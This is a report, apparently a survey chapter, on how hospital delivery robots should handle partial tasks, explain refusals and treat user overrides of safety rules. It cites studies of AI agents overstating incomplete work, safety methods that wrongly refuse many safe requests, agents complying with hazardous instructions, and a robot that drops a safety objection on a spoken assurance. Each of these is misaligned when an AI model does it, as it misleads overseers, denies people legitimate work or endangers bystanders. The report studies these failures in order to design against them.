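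Part of a task may be safe to carry out but useless without the rest. Half an order of dressings is still useful, but a powdered drug is no use without the liquid that dissolves it. The planner can treat such a pair as one goal, which it must achieve completely or not at all.

Before the robot leaves, the user needs to know which parts of the task it will not do, so that there is time to arrange something else. Going only to the desk passes all four checks if the robot leaves the medicine in the pharmacy and tells the nurse. If the robot instead carries the medicine to the edge of the wet floor and stops there, the locked box keeps the medicine safe, but the trip is useful only if someone has agreed to collect it.

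### Writing "if you start, finish or undo"

A designer can also make this a formal requirement:

G (started → F[0,m] (finished ∨ undone))

The arrow means "implies". Whenever the robot has started the task, it must finish or undo it within m minutes. A robot that never starts satisfies the formula, which is right because the formula shouldn't force it to begin a dangerous task. Without the time limit, the robot could leave a door open for a month and still comply.

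The requirement for the locked room could be G (unlocked → F[0,5] locked). A time limit alone is not enough for the stove, because a robot could leave the room and return just before the limit. Adding G (stove on → (robot beside stove U stove off)), where U stands for "until", requires the robot to stay beside the stove until the stove is off.

Suppose the soup takes 8 minutes to heat and the robot has to leave for an urgent delivery in 5. It could switch the stove on and then off again, which would satisfy the rule but leave the soup cold. An oversubscription planner would give the soup no value unless it was hot, so the robot would have no reason to start.

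This requirement has to be a hard constraint. If breaking it only lowers the plan's score, as in the reward method of Tůmová and colleagues, the planner may leave the door open to complete another job. The statements must also describe the state of the world, since a command to turn off the stove doesn't prove that the stove is off. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot planner whose prompt has the model treat past actions as attempts and check new images before choosing the next step.

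### Whether language models report what they left out

A language-model planner can drop part of a task without telling anyone, so a good reply makes the problem clear before the robot acts. If someone asks a robot to put a book on the shelf and keep it on the table, Yeke and colleagues' sample answer is that it can't do both. *OntoPlan* includes an infeasible request and a reply asking whether the robot should go ahead with only three books. Neither example shows how often robots finish part of a job and report it as complete.

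Larger studies have found software agents overstating what they completed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents commonly oversell incomplete work, and that those that complete more of a task are not reliably more honest about the rest. It suggests that training may reward the appearance of completion. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved, though this figure doesn't measure how often agents make unfaithful claims. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place.

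The output format can make honest reporting harder. The prompt in *HEIR* (2026) lets a robot planner answer "continue", "switch" or "done". If one jar is on the tray and the other is still in the gripper, the correct answer is "continue". But none of the three answers means that the robot has placed one jar and can't place the other. The planner in *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents* could record this in its field for what it has completed and what remains.

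*CURA* (2026), which concerns agents that operate computers, tells the planner to report before starting if a task seems impossible, but still to write a best-effort plan for another model to attempt. This is reasonable on a virtual machine that can be reset. A robot should attempt such a plan only if the plan passes the checks on stopping points and undoing.

Benchmarks rarely measure all of this. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) scores a trial 1 if the robot has satisfied the instruction at the end and 0 otherwise. *FEIJOA* (2026) also reports the share of subgoals completed in failed trials. On tasks with three to five skills, its robot succeeded in 12 of 18 trials (67%) and completed an average of 53% of the subgoals in the other six. Counting that partial progress would raise the overall score to about 84%. *PDDL benchmarks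 for oversubscription planning* (2019) gives each goal a value of 10 and sets the budget at 25% to 100% of the best known cost of achieving all the goals.

Neither way of scoring robots distinguishes an honest report from a false one in the two-item order.

| What the robot does | All-or-nothing score | Share of subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the dressings and reports that the medicine is missing | 0 | 50% |
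| Delivers the dressings and reports that the order is complete | 0 | 50% |
| Does nothing and explains why | 0 | 0% |

In the second case, the nurse doesn't send anyone for the medicine, so the patient is worse off than if the robot had done nothing and explained why. A benchmark should score the accuracy of the robot's report separately, along with whether the robot left everything in a safe state.

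A hospital can report most of what a robot did and didn't do without relying on the language model to describe it accurately. The planner has a list of the requirements it dropped, and sensors can confirm which deliveries took place. Software can put both into a fixed template to produce a message such as "Dressings delivered at 22:13. Medicine not delivered; it is still in the pharmacy."

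## Refusing a task and explaining why

A robot has to refuse a task if it can't do any useful part of it and the user rejects every change the robot can offer. The user then needs to know why, because the reason affects what she should do next.

### Three meanings of "I can't"

A robot might say "I can't" because it is physically unable to do the task, because a rule forbids the task, or because its planner ran out of time. Users may hear the same refusal in all three cases, although each case calls for a different response.

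| Refusal | When it is true | Example | What the nurse can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot" | No plan exists, even without the safety rules | She wants the medicine within 3 minutes, and the fastest route takes 4 | Send someone faster or allow more time |
| "I am not permitted" | Plans exist, but all of them break a safety rule | She wants it within 10 minutes, and only Routes A and C are fast enough | Change the request or ask whoever is responsible for the rule |
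| "I found no way" | The search ended without a plan or a proof | The planner timed out | Let it search longer or suggest a route |

Software can tell these apart with two planner calls. The first looks for a plan that meets every requirement, and the second leaves out the safety rules. For the delivery, the first call proves that no plan exists and the second finds Route A, so the right answer is "I am not permitted". If the first call ends without a plan or a proof, the robot should say that it found no way to do the task. If the first call proves that no plan exists and the second times out, the robot can say that it can't do the task within its rules, but not whether the rules are the reason.

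Giving the wrong reason for a refusal can waste the user's time. If the planner timed out but the robot says the task isn't permitted, a nurse may argue with the ward manager about a rule that didn't cause the failure.

### What a useful refusal contains

A useful refusal names the requirements that clash, the facts about the world that make them clash, and a change that would make the task possible. Suppose the nurse makes her request at 22:10. The robot could reply:

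> "I'm not permitted to take either route that would get the medicine to you by 22:20. The short corridor will be wet until about 22:40, and I may not enter the quiet ward after 22:00. I can take the long way and arrive at 22:24, or you can send someone to the pharmacy. Shall I take the long way?"

The reply mentions everything in the conflict set {S1, S2, T} and leaves out K, which is not part of the conflict. If it mentioned only the wet floor, the nurse might tell the robot to go through the quiet ward instead, and the robot would have to refuse again. Including the facts also lets her correct the robot's map, for example if she has just walked down the corridor and found it dry.

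As with revisions, the robot should suggest only changes that the listener is entitled to make, so it shouldn't ask the nurse whether she would prefer the wet corridor or the quiet ward. The theft experiment by Jackson and Williams suggests that such a question could also make her think the robot considers both options permissible.

The robot also has to refuse early enough for the nurse to send someone else. If it drives to the edge of the wet floor before reporting the problem, it may leave too little time for that.

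### Tracing the conflict to the user's own sentences

*Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presented one of the first systems that explain in ordinary language why a robot can't do a task. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues) later extended the system to tasks that fail because of what the environment might do.

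Their software parses each sentence, looks up the verb in a database of verbs and their usual arguments, and writes LTL formulas. "Go to the hallway", for example, becomes three formulas: at the start, the robot has not visited the hallway; once it visits, the visit stays recorded; and a visit must eventually be recorded. A data structure called a generation tree records which sentence each formula came from. If no controller can satisfy the specification, the software finds a minimal group of conflicting formulas and uses the tree to identify the sentences that produced them.

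In one example, a user gives a hospital robot four instructions: don't turn on the camera in any restricted area, avoid the lounge, start in the central hall, and always keep the camera on. "Restricted areas" covers every room except the lounge, the closet and the kitchen, so the first instruction expands into a separate rule for each of the other rooms. The explanation includes only the rules for three hall areas and lists all four instructions as causes. The lounge instruction is a cause because without it the robot could move into the lounge as it switched the camera on.

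This output shows the user each sentence she gave and how the software interpreted it. If the software mistook a hallway for a restricted area, she can see the error, which helps catch the false conflicts discussed earlier.

Even with an explanation, the user may have to work out part of the problem. In another example, the robot must carry meals to all the patient rooms without entering any public room, and the software counts the central hall as public. The system analyses one goal at a time, so it explains only why the robot can't reach room 1. A user who cancels that delivery may then learn that another room has the same problem. The sentence-by-sentence explanations also list the conflicting instructions without describing the map, so the user has to figure out that the robot must cross the central hall to reach the room. The system doesn't explain failures caused by the robot's speed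 or turning circle.

In the delivery task, the nurse wrote only one of the conflicting sentences. Other people wrote S1 and S2, so the generation tree would also have to record who wrote each rule. The robot could then tell the nurse whom to ask about a rule.

### Excuses

In a second kind of explanation, the robot states what would have to be different for it to do the task. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) defines an excuse as a change to the starting situation that would make a plan possible. The change may add objects but not remove them, and it must not alter facts that directly contribute to the goal. Without the second restriction, a robot told to go to the kitchen could offer the excuse "if I were already in the kitchen".

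In their main example, a robot in room 0 has to reach room 1. Door 1, which leads there, is locked, and its key is in room 2. Door 2, which leads to room 2, is also locked, and its key is in room 1. Many changes would help, so Göbelbecker and colleagues narrow them down in three steps:

- An acceptable excuse contains no unnecessary changes. Moving both keys to room 0 isn't acceptable, because moving either one is enough.
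- A good excuse has no better explanation behind it. "If door 1 were unlocked" isn't good, because the robot could unlock door 1 itself if door 2 were open.
- A perfect excuse is a good excuse with the lowest cost, using costs that a designer has assigned to each fact.

Sometimes each of two excuses would let the robot bring about the other. If door 2 were open, the robot could fetch the key to door 1, enter room 1 and pick up the key to door 2. If it already had the key to door 2, it could open that door. Göbelbecker and colleagues count both as good excuses.

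For the standard planning languages studied, finding an excuse is in the same complexity class as planning itself if the excuse can add only a limited number of objects. Without that limit, the problem is undecidable in the richer of those languages, because the new objects could serve as the memory of a computer running any program.

The delivery would be possible if either the corridor were dry or it were not yet 22:00. Nobody can change the time, so a designer would give that change a penalty high enough to rule it out. The robot would then say that it could deliver on time if the corridor were dry, and the nurse could ask a cleaner to dry it.

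The method can't suggest arriving at 22:24, because that changes the goal. Göbelbecker and colleagues exclude such changes because ignoring a goal doesn't usually explain the failure to reach it. To offer the nurse both options, a robot needs correction sets as well as excuses.

Excuses can also reveal a faulty sensor. The research grew out of a project on a household robot whose vision often failed to detect an object on a table. When such a robot says it could do the task if there were a cup on the table, a user who can see the cup knows the camera missed it.

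### Answering "why not?"

After a refusal, people often ask about a particular alternative. A contrastive answer explains why the robot chose one plan over another. In March 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues published a framework that computes such answers from conflict sets and correction sets. They collected their question types by interviewing the future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company.

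To answer "why not X?", the software takes every conflict set that contains only X and requirements that the current plan meets. It removes X from each set and reports the smallest groups that remain. Suppose the robot proposes Route B, and the nurse asks why it can't arrive within 10 minutes (T). Removing T from {S1, S2, T} leaves {S1, S2}, so the software reports that no plan can meet her deadline and follow both S1 and S2.

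The software answers "How could you do X?" by using the correction sets that don't contain X. For T, these are {S1} and {S2}, so the robot would have to give up S1 or S2 to do T. The framework treats every requirement as a goal that the user may drop, which is reasonable for a family's evening plans. In a hospital, though, the software should withhold this answer from the nurse or tell her who can decide.

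Language models translate the questions and answers, while a planner and a separate explanation program do the computing. One model suggests questions, a second matches the user's question to a formal type, and a third turns the resulting sets into English. A fourth can translate new goals into logic, but Fouilhé and colleagues turned it off for their user study so that all participants had the same problem.

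The study's 131 participants, recruited online, chose activities for a family's afternoon. The problem had 19 goals, 224 conflict sets and 313 correction sets, and participants had 15 minutes to find the highest-scoring plan they could. Sixty-six could ask questions in their own words or click on suggestions. The other 65 chose from a fixed menu of questions and got answers from templates.

| | Language model | Templates |
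|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum score | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores wasn't statistically significant, but participants with the language-model interface rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. They asked fewer questions, though one question could trigger several queries, and their questions led to an average of 41.7 queries per participant.

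In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. That accounts for about 11% of the variation in scores. More motivated people may have both asked more questions and scored higher. The template group showed no such correlation.

Fouilhé and colleagues added suggested questions because people in a pilot study struggled to think of their own. These suggestions made up 61.7% of the questions asked. Half the conversations ended after one question and answer, so the first answer has to be useful on its own.

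The study used one scheduling puzzle, with no robot or safety rules. Its main lesson for refusals is that people can find an explanation more helpful without making measurably better decisions.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

A language model can write a convincing reason that has nothing to do with the planner's result. In a manual check of 100 questions from a study by Fouilhé and colleagues, the software identified 91 correctly. The researchers didn't measure whether the final explanations were correct, because summarized explanations are difficult to check.

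Safety Chip, the monitor built by Yang and colleagues, decides which actions to block, and the language model only explains why. The model's prompt contains the rules in English, the blocked action and the statements whose truth values changed. A bad explanation therefore can't unblock the action, but it can still mislead people. For example, if the monitor blocks Route C because of the quiet ward, the model might wrongly write that the floor is wet, because S1 is also in its prompt.

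The problem is worse if a language model does the planning. The model may refuse and give a reason, but there is no separate record to check that reason against.

Some safety checks don't produce a reason. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate that computes a safety score from each instruction and the camera images, and ends the task if the score is at or below a threshold. The score doesn't identify which rule the task would break, so the robot can truthfully say only that a safety check rejected the task. A language model asked to explain the score afterwards would be guessing.

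One way to keep explanations accurate is to generate them directly from records. Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, define types of failure and explanation templates for robots with action scripts and beliefs that software can inspect. Perera and Veloso (2018), in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, let users ask a robot about its past trips. The robot searches its logs for the time and distance travelled, so people can check the answers.

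If a language model writes the refusal, software can check the draft before the robot says it. First, it can extract the requirements the draft cites as reasons and compare them with the conflict set. For the delivery, the draft should cite exactly S1, S2 and T. Second, it can use the planner to test any change the draft suggests. "I could be on time if the corridor were dry" passes because Route A then works, but "I could be on time if my box were unlocked" fails.

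Both checks are necessary. A draft that cites only the quiet-ward rule would pass the second check, because dropping S2 does open Route C, but it leaves out the wet floor. If a draft fails either check, the robot can use a template instead. Templates can sound stiff, but participants who used them did about as well in the family-planning study. A hospital could therefore use a template for the refusal and a language model for follow-up questions.

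### How often robots refuse dangerous tasks

Early robot planners based on language models rarely refused hazardous tasks. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) tested such agents in simulated homes. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 450 of the benchmark's 750 tasks were hazardous, and agents rejected only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that the most cautious of eight agents rejected 10%. Upgrading the language model improved planning but had little effect on safety awareness.

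An agent can recognise a hazard and still not refuse the task. The same 2026 review of benchmarks describes AGENTSAFE, a 2025 test that scored perception, planning and execution separately. Some models were good at perceiving hazards but rejected almost nothing. A low success rate on dangerous tasks doesn't show that an agent is cautious either, because it may have tried and failed. When *SafeMind* ran GPT-4o agents on SafeAgentBench, the existing agents tended to comply with hazardous instructions and differed mainly in whether they succeeded.

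Making an agent more cautious can also make it refuse harmless tasks. *MADRA* (2025) compared ordinary agents with two safety methods. Safety-CoT has a model reason about safety step by step, while MADRA has several models debate the risk.

| Method | Unsafe instructions refused | Safe instructions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | Almost none | About 48–68% |
| Safety-CoT | 85% | 32% |
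| MADRA | 92% | 73% |

Safety-CoT wrongly refused up to 40% of safe instructions. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests in a hospital are dangerous. A robot using Safety-CoT would refuse 8 or 9 of them, along with up to 396 of the 990 safe requests. At the upper end, only about 2% of its refusals would be justified, and staff would soon learn to ignore the reasons it gives.

Later tests cover more than refusal. The ASIMOV benchmarks began with Sermanet and colleagues' work on robot constitutions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a second version that also tests whether models keep to the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), no major model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, had a constraint violation rate below 30%. A model could lower this rate by finding a better plan as well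 as by refusing.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, in which a language model directs another model that moves the robot. Google DeepMind (2026) says it measures whether the first model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. The delivery requires similar skills. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the company's new model made significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting nearby people, but it doesn't give refusal rates. Both accounts come from Google DeepMind, which developed the test and the model.

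Zhu and colleagues tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. The robot should refuse some tasks, such as putting "the item on the left" into water when the item is a phone. It can do others safely, such as moving a cup to a coaster without carrying it over a laptop. Harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%, where "harm" includes actions that could have caused injury, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The highest rate equals 10 out of 13, so it probably comes from the 13 physical tasks.

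The scoring makes it harder to do well by refusing everything. In the simulation, the robot should refuse 29 of the 92 tasks from the start. A robot that refused every task would cause no harm, but it would succeed safely in only about 32% of them.

LEASH, the safety system that Zhu and colleagues propose, also separates refusing a task from refusing an action. Its first gate can end a task, but if a later gate rejects an action, the planner has to try again. In the delivery, if a later gate rejected Route A, the planner would make another attempt instead of refusing the task. With LEASH, harm rates fell for all six models, four of them caused no harm on the physical robot, and task completion stayed largely the same.

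Some models became overly cautious when people were near the physical robot, although they had handled similar scenes well in simulation. Simulations may therefore underestimate how often a robot would refuse ordinary work in a hospital, where people are almost always nearby.

### How people receive a refusal

There is little direct evidence about how the wording of a refusal affects trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes existing studies of trust and refusal as small and hard to reproduce. It introduces a simulated benchmark that scores safety and social acceptability together, because a robot that obeys every order can hurt someone and one that refuses bluntly may lose people's cooperation. A simulation can compare training methods, but its results depend on how accurately it models people.

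Politeness is one possible remedy. In *How can a robot signal its incapability to perform a certain task*, Lohan, Deshmukh and Aylett studied Alex, an office robot that delivers messages and phone calls. Its battery doesn't last a full working day, and it can't move around while it recharges, so it uses politeness to make up for being unavailable. Here the robot is unable to do the task, and nobody is likely to argue with that reason. When a robot refuses because of a rule, the user may think the rule is wrong, and an apology doesn't tell her whom to ask about it.

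Jackson and Williams provide the clearest evidence that wording matters, since their two videos differed only in how the robot answered the same request. But they compared a refusal with a clarifying question rather than two ways of refusing, and the request was to do something criminal. Their results don't show whether a nurse would accept "I may not enter the quiet ward after 22:00" more readily than "I can't do that".

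A hospital could test this by giving different nurses differently worded refusals and counting how many send a colleague in time, accept the later delivery, or tell the robot to go through the quiet ward anyway. These counts would be more useful than trust ratings alone, which could be misleading because a polite refusal with a false reason might get a high score.

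## Whether a user may override a safety rule

After the robot has refused and explained why, the nurse may tell it to go anyway. An override is a person's instruction that suspends or weakens a safety rule. Postponing the deadline would change only the nurse's own request, but ordering the robot across the wet floor or through the quiet ward would override a rule that protects other people. Whether the robot should obey depends on who is responsible for the rule, who could get hurt, and whether the robot can tell who is speaking.

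### Who owns the rule

A hospital robot follows rules from several owners, and a reasonable policy treats them differently.

| Owner | Example | Who may suspend it | For how long | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Keep emergency exits clear | Nobody on site, unless the law itself provides an exception | As the law specifies | As the law requires |
| Maker | Slow down near people | A trained technician, using a mode that the maker built in | While the technician stays in control | Service log |
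| Site operator | S1 and S2 | The person the hospital has put in charge of that rule | One trip | Name, time, reason and outcome |
| User | "Don't come in while I'm on the phone" | The user who made it | Until she restores it | Entry in the task history |

A rule can have two owners. If a drug law also requires the locked box, the pharmacy can't waive K on its own.

S1 and S2 are both the hospital's rules, but different people should be able to suspend them. S2 protects sleeping patients. The ward manager knows who those patients are and how badly they need rest, so the hospital can reasonably let her admit the robot once. S1 protects anyone who walks through the corridor, and nobody can ask them all for permission. But a facilities supervisor can remove most of the danger by posting someone at each end of the corridor while the robot crosses.

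The nurse who ordered the medicine shouldn't be able to suspend either rule. Even if she is senior, she doesn't know who is asleep in another ward. There is also little time to find someone who does. To arrive on time, the robot can wait at most 6 minutes for the supervisor to close the corridor if it takes Route A, or 3 minutes for the ward manager to answer if it takes Route C.

### What factories already allow

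Factories have long needed to weaken safety functions temporarily, for example when a technician has to stand beside a moving robot to program it. The February 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has separate clauses in Part 2 on operating modes, enabling devices, muting and the overriding of protective devices (ISO, 2025).

An operating mode determines who controls the robot and how fast it may move. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the standard covers automatic, manual reduced-speed and manual high-speed modes. A technician chooses between them with a selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch, or with another method that restricts access, such as a code.

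In the manual modes, the technician typically holds an enabling device, usually a three-position switch that lets the robot move only while it is held in the middle position. A frightened person may let go or clench their hand, and either action stops the robot. The reduced speed can be at most 250 millimetres per second, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. If a technician takes half a second to react, the robot travels 12.5 centimetres at that speed, compared with 50 centimetres at 1 metre per second.

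Muting does not require a person to act. *Functional safety*, a guide from the sensor maker SICK, quotes the definition in another machine standard, ISO 13849, as a "temporary automatic suspension of a safety function". For example, a light curtain at the entrance to a pallet machine stops the machine if anything breaks the beams. When sensors detect a full pallet approaching, the control system suspends that function so the pallet can enter. Under the standards quoted by ABB, a maker of industrial controllers, the sensor signals should be present throughout. If they are not, an incorrect sequence or an expired time limit must lock the machine or prevent it from restarting. An indicator must also show when muting is active.

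If a pallet gets stuck in the curtain, an operator may need to override the stop by hand to clear the pallet. Documentation for PLCnext, a platform for industrial controllers, requires the override control to be next to an emergency stop button, where the operator has a full view of the area. The override ends automatically when the area is clear, when a preset time runs out or when another error occurs.

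Suspending a safeguard even briefly can endanger people who don't know about it. Sens2B, a sensor supplier, describes a station where an approaching forklift truck switches off the light barrier. A person on foot might see the truck break the beams, assume the machine has stopped and walk in. Sens2B says a new draft of the relevant German standard no longer permits this arrangement.

These methods replace one protection with another, such as a lower speed or a hand on a switch. A hospital could do the same by requiring the robot to drive through the quiet ward at half speed, to make less noise. The robot would then spend 6 minutes in the ward instead of 3, and Route C would take 10 minutes in total, which would meet the deadline only if the robot left immediately. If the ward manager took 2 minutes to answer, the medicine would arrive 2 minutes late by Route C and 6 minutes late by Route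 B.

### Which standards apply to a hospital robot

ISO 10218 wouldn't normally cover the delivery robot, because its scope excludes medical and healthcare uses and service robots in places open to the public. The Slovak standards office's edition of Part 1, *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (ÚNMS SR, 2025), also excludes hazards that arise from a robot being on a moving platform.

The standard for service robots is ISO 13482, from 2014. Its replacement entered formal approval in July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/FDIS 13482*, and ISO still listed it as a final draft in the approval phase in June 2026. The draft covers personal and commercial robots but is not intended for medical applications, so a hospital would have to find out whether carrying medicine counts as a medical application.

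The word "user" can also cause confusion. In ISO 10218-2, the user is the entity responsible for using the robot application, which here would be the hospital. A permission the standard gives the user therefore doesn't automatically extend to a nurse talking to a robot.

European law is changing too. On 7 September 2026, the EU listed the new ISO 10218 editions as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive, so machines that follow them are presumed to meet the legal requirements the standards cover. EVSINT's *Industrial Robot Safety Standards Explained* (2026), a robot supplier's guide, says that Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the Directive by January 2027. The European Commission has drafted a request for standards to support the Regulation. A hospital that wants to let staff suspend safety functions should therefore check its plans against the Regulation as well as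 the current rules.

### The case for overrides

The argument for letting people override safety rules rests on four claims:

1. Rules are incomplete, because their authors can't foresee every situation.
2. A person on the spot often knows something that the robot doesn't.
3. Refusing can hurt someone.
4. Adults may accept risks to themselves.

Rules are clearly incomplete, as the example of the warning sign on the wet floor showed. But the person who asks for a missing exception shouldn't necessarily be the one to grant it. The hospital can think through an exception for warning signs and add it once, and the robot can then use it every time.

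A person's extra knowledge sometimes makes an override unnecessary. If the nurse reports that the corridor is dry and the robot's sensors confirm it, Route A breaks no rule. An override is more useful when she knows why the task matters, for instance that the medicine is for a severe allergic reaction.

In that case, refusing may be more dangerous than obeying. In the earlier example, the risk of serious harm was 1 in 10,000 from crossing the wet floor and 1 in 100 from arriving 4 minutes late. Suppose staff claim an emergency 1,000 times, and 10 of the claims are true. If the robot always obeys, it prevents 0.1 serious harms on average and causes 0.1. Obeying therefore prevents more serious harm than it causes if more than 1% of the claims are true.

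This is a strong argument against demanding proof of every emergency, but it depends on the numbers. If breaking the rule had a 1 in 50 chance of seriously injuring someone, acting on even a true claim would do more harm than good. The share of true claims could also fall below 1% once staff learned that saying "emergency" always works.

Consent can justify an override when the user requesting it is the only person at risk. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, and a user asks it to come within 0.2 metres to hand her a cup. She can accept that risk if she understands it, is free to refuse and can change her mind at any time. The robot should relax the distance only for her and still stay at least 0.5 metres from a colleague beside her.

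This justification covers few workplace rules. An employee whose manager is waiting may not feel free to refuse, and a confused patient may not understand the danger. The nurse can't consent on behalf of people who are asleep or walking down a corridor.

### How obedient should a robot be?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this question with a mathematical model. At each step, a person gives an order and the robot decides whether to follow it. Both want the outcome that is best for the person, but only she knows what she values, so the robot has to infer it from her orders. She also makes mistakes:

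probability of ordering an action ∝ exp(Q/β)

where Q is the action's value to her and β measures how random her orders are. As β approaches zero, she always orders the best action.

Suppose one route is worth 4 points to the user, another is worth nothing, and β is 2, as in most of the paper's simulations. The user orders the better route with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%. A robot that always obeys therefore takes the worse route about 12% of the time, losing an average of about 0.48 points per order.

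Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of a person's past orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot gains in the long run from disobeying, but the more slowly it learns what the person wants.

These results assume that the robot's model includes everything the nurse cares about. Suppose the robot considers only delay, and it can leave now, in 5 minutes or in 10. If delay is bad, leaving now is best, and if delay is good, waiting 10 minutes is best. Waiting 5 minutes is never best, so the robot would disobey an order to do that. But the nurse may have given that order because she knows a pharmacist is about to bring a second drug.

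In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant factors disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant factors obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but they still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many factors rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing factors. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its own method, given only one order to learn from, would have chosen the ordered action. If the model is adequate, the two should match nearly every time. If they don't, the robot keeps obeying. This check improved results when the model was missing factors and did not worsen them in the long run when it wasn't. They conclude that robots should eventually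 decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

This conclusion supports obeying the nurse about her own request but gives little reason to let her suspend S2. The model contains only one person, and success means giving her what she values. It leaves out the patients in the quiet ward, and her order is no evidence that they would accept being woken. The model also treats bad orders as random mistakes, so it doesn't cover lies. All the results come from proofs and simulations, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't make mistakes in this simple way.

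### The case against overrides

The most serious objection to letting a user override a safety rule is that someone else often bears the risk. Someone else may also benefit, such as the patient waiting for the medicine, but that patient's interest doesn't entitle his nurse to decide for everyone else. She naturally cares more about him than about strangers in another ward. The ward manager isn't neutral either, but speaking for the patients in the quiet ward is part of her job.

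A spoken order also doesn't prove that the speaker has authority. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an instruction:

| Condition | What the robot checks |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does it know how to do the task? |
| Capacity | Is it physically able to do it? |
| Priority and timing | Can it do it now? |
| Social role | Does the speaker's role oblige it to obey? |
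| Permissibility | Would the task violate a principle? |

In one robot software system, supervisors can give the robot ordinary goals, but only administrators can give it certain reserved ones. The system also treats a goal as unsafe if it might harm anyone, including the robot, and the robot may decline an unsafe goal even if the speaker's role would otherwise oblige it to obey.

In one demonstration, a person tells a small humanoid robot to walk forward near the edge of a surface. Its sonar detects no support ahead, so it refuses. The person repeats the order, and the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person then says, "I will catch you." The robot accepts this, and when the person gives the order again, it walks forward.

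This behaviour is sensible if the person is standing close by with their arms out. But the robot drops its safety objection because of what the speaker says, and Briggs and Scheutz describe no check that the speaker is able to catch the robot or entitled to risk it. In the hospital, "the floor is dry now" could have the same effect. It sounds like a correction to the map, but if the robot believes it without checking the floor, anyone can use it to override the safety rule.

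Two general ranks are also too coarse for a hospital. The head of the pharmacy might be an administrator, but that shouldn't allow her to send robots through the quiet ward. The hospital needs to record who may suspend each rule.

People may also lie, or give in to pressure from someone more senior. A ban on all overrides would avoid this, but it might lead staff to work around the rules, such as by pushing the robot across the wet floor by hand. Similarly, factory workers may use the emergency stop for ordinary stops when they lack a convenient control for them. IBF Solutions says the 2025 standards added a "normal stop" function partly to reduce this misuse.

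The last objection is habituation: if the ward manager gets ten requests a night and nine are harmless, she may approve the tenth without reading it. It helps to make requests rarer and to change rules that cause too many of them. If she admits the robot on 28 nights out of 30, S2 is probably too broad, and the hospital should rewrite it. The rule's author, like the participants in the factory study by Wilde and colleagues, may not have realised how much it would slow the robot. But frequent overrides could also mean that staff have stopped taking the danger seriously.

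### A workable procedure

Suppose the nurse asks for the medicine at 22:10 and insists on Route C. The hospital could use this procedure:

1. **Identify the speaker.** The robot reads her badge and finds that she can't suspend S2, so it contacts the ward manager.
2. **State the rule and the consequence.** The robot tells the ward manager that it would spend 3 minutes in her ward and might wake patients, and that the medicine would otherwise arrive after the 22:20 deadline.
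3. **Limit the exception.** She approves one passage by this robot, before 22:20.
4. **Plan again.** The planner checks that Route C meets all the other requirements.
5. **Show that the exception is active.** A light on the robot and a message at the ward's desk tell staff why it is there.
6. **Log it.** The software records who approved the exception, when, for what reason and what happened.
7. **Restore the rule.** S2 applies again when the robot leaves the ward or the time runs out.

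The software shouldn't delete S2 during the trip. It can replace "always, not in the quiet ward" with

G (quiet → permit)

where "permit" is true only while the exception is active. The planner can then handle the exception like any other condition, and nobody has to remember to put the rule back.

If the ward manager answers at 22:12, the robot reaches her ward at 22:15, leaves it at 22:18 and delivers the medicine at 22:19. It needs 3 minutes to cross the ward, so it must not enter after 22:17. If the permit expires while the robot is still inside, it should leave by the quickest safe route, because stopping among the sleeping patients would prolong the disturbance.

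An exception to S1 would need a different condition. The permit should be true only while both ends of the corridor are closed, and the robot should confirm with its sensors that nobody is there. If the robot crosses at half speed, it spends two minutes on the wet floor instead of one, and Route A takes 5 minutes. The supervisor then has 5 minutes to close the corridor instead of 6.

Sometimes nobody with authority will answer in time. The hospital could let any identified nurse declare an emergency and suspend S2 for one trip, and have the ward manager review the decision the next morning. This is reasonable where the possible harm is lost sleep. For a rule that prevents serious injuries, a later review may come too late, so the hospital should have a second person on call who can approve exceptions.

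### Why the language model shouldn't grant exceptions

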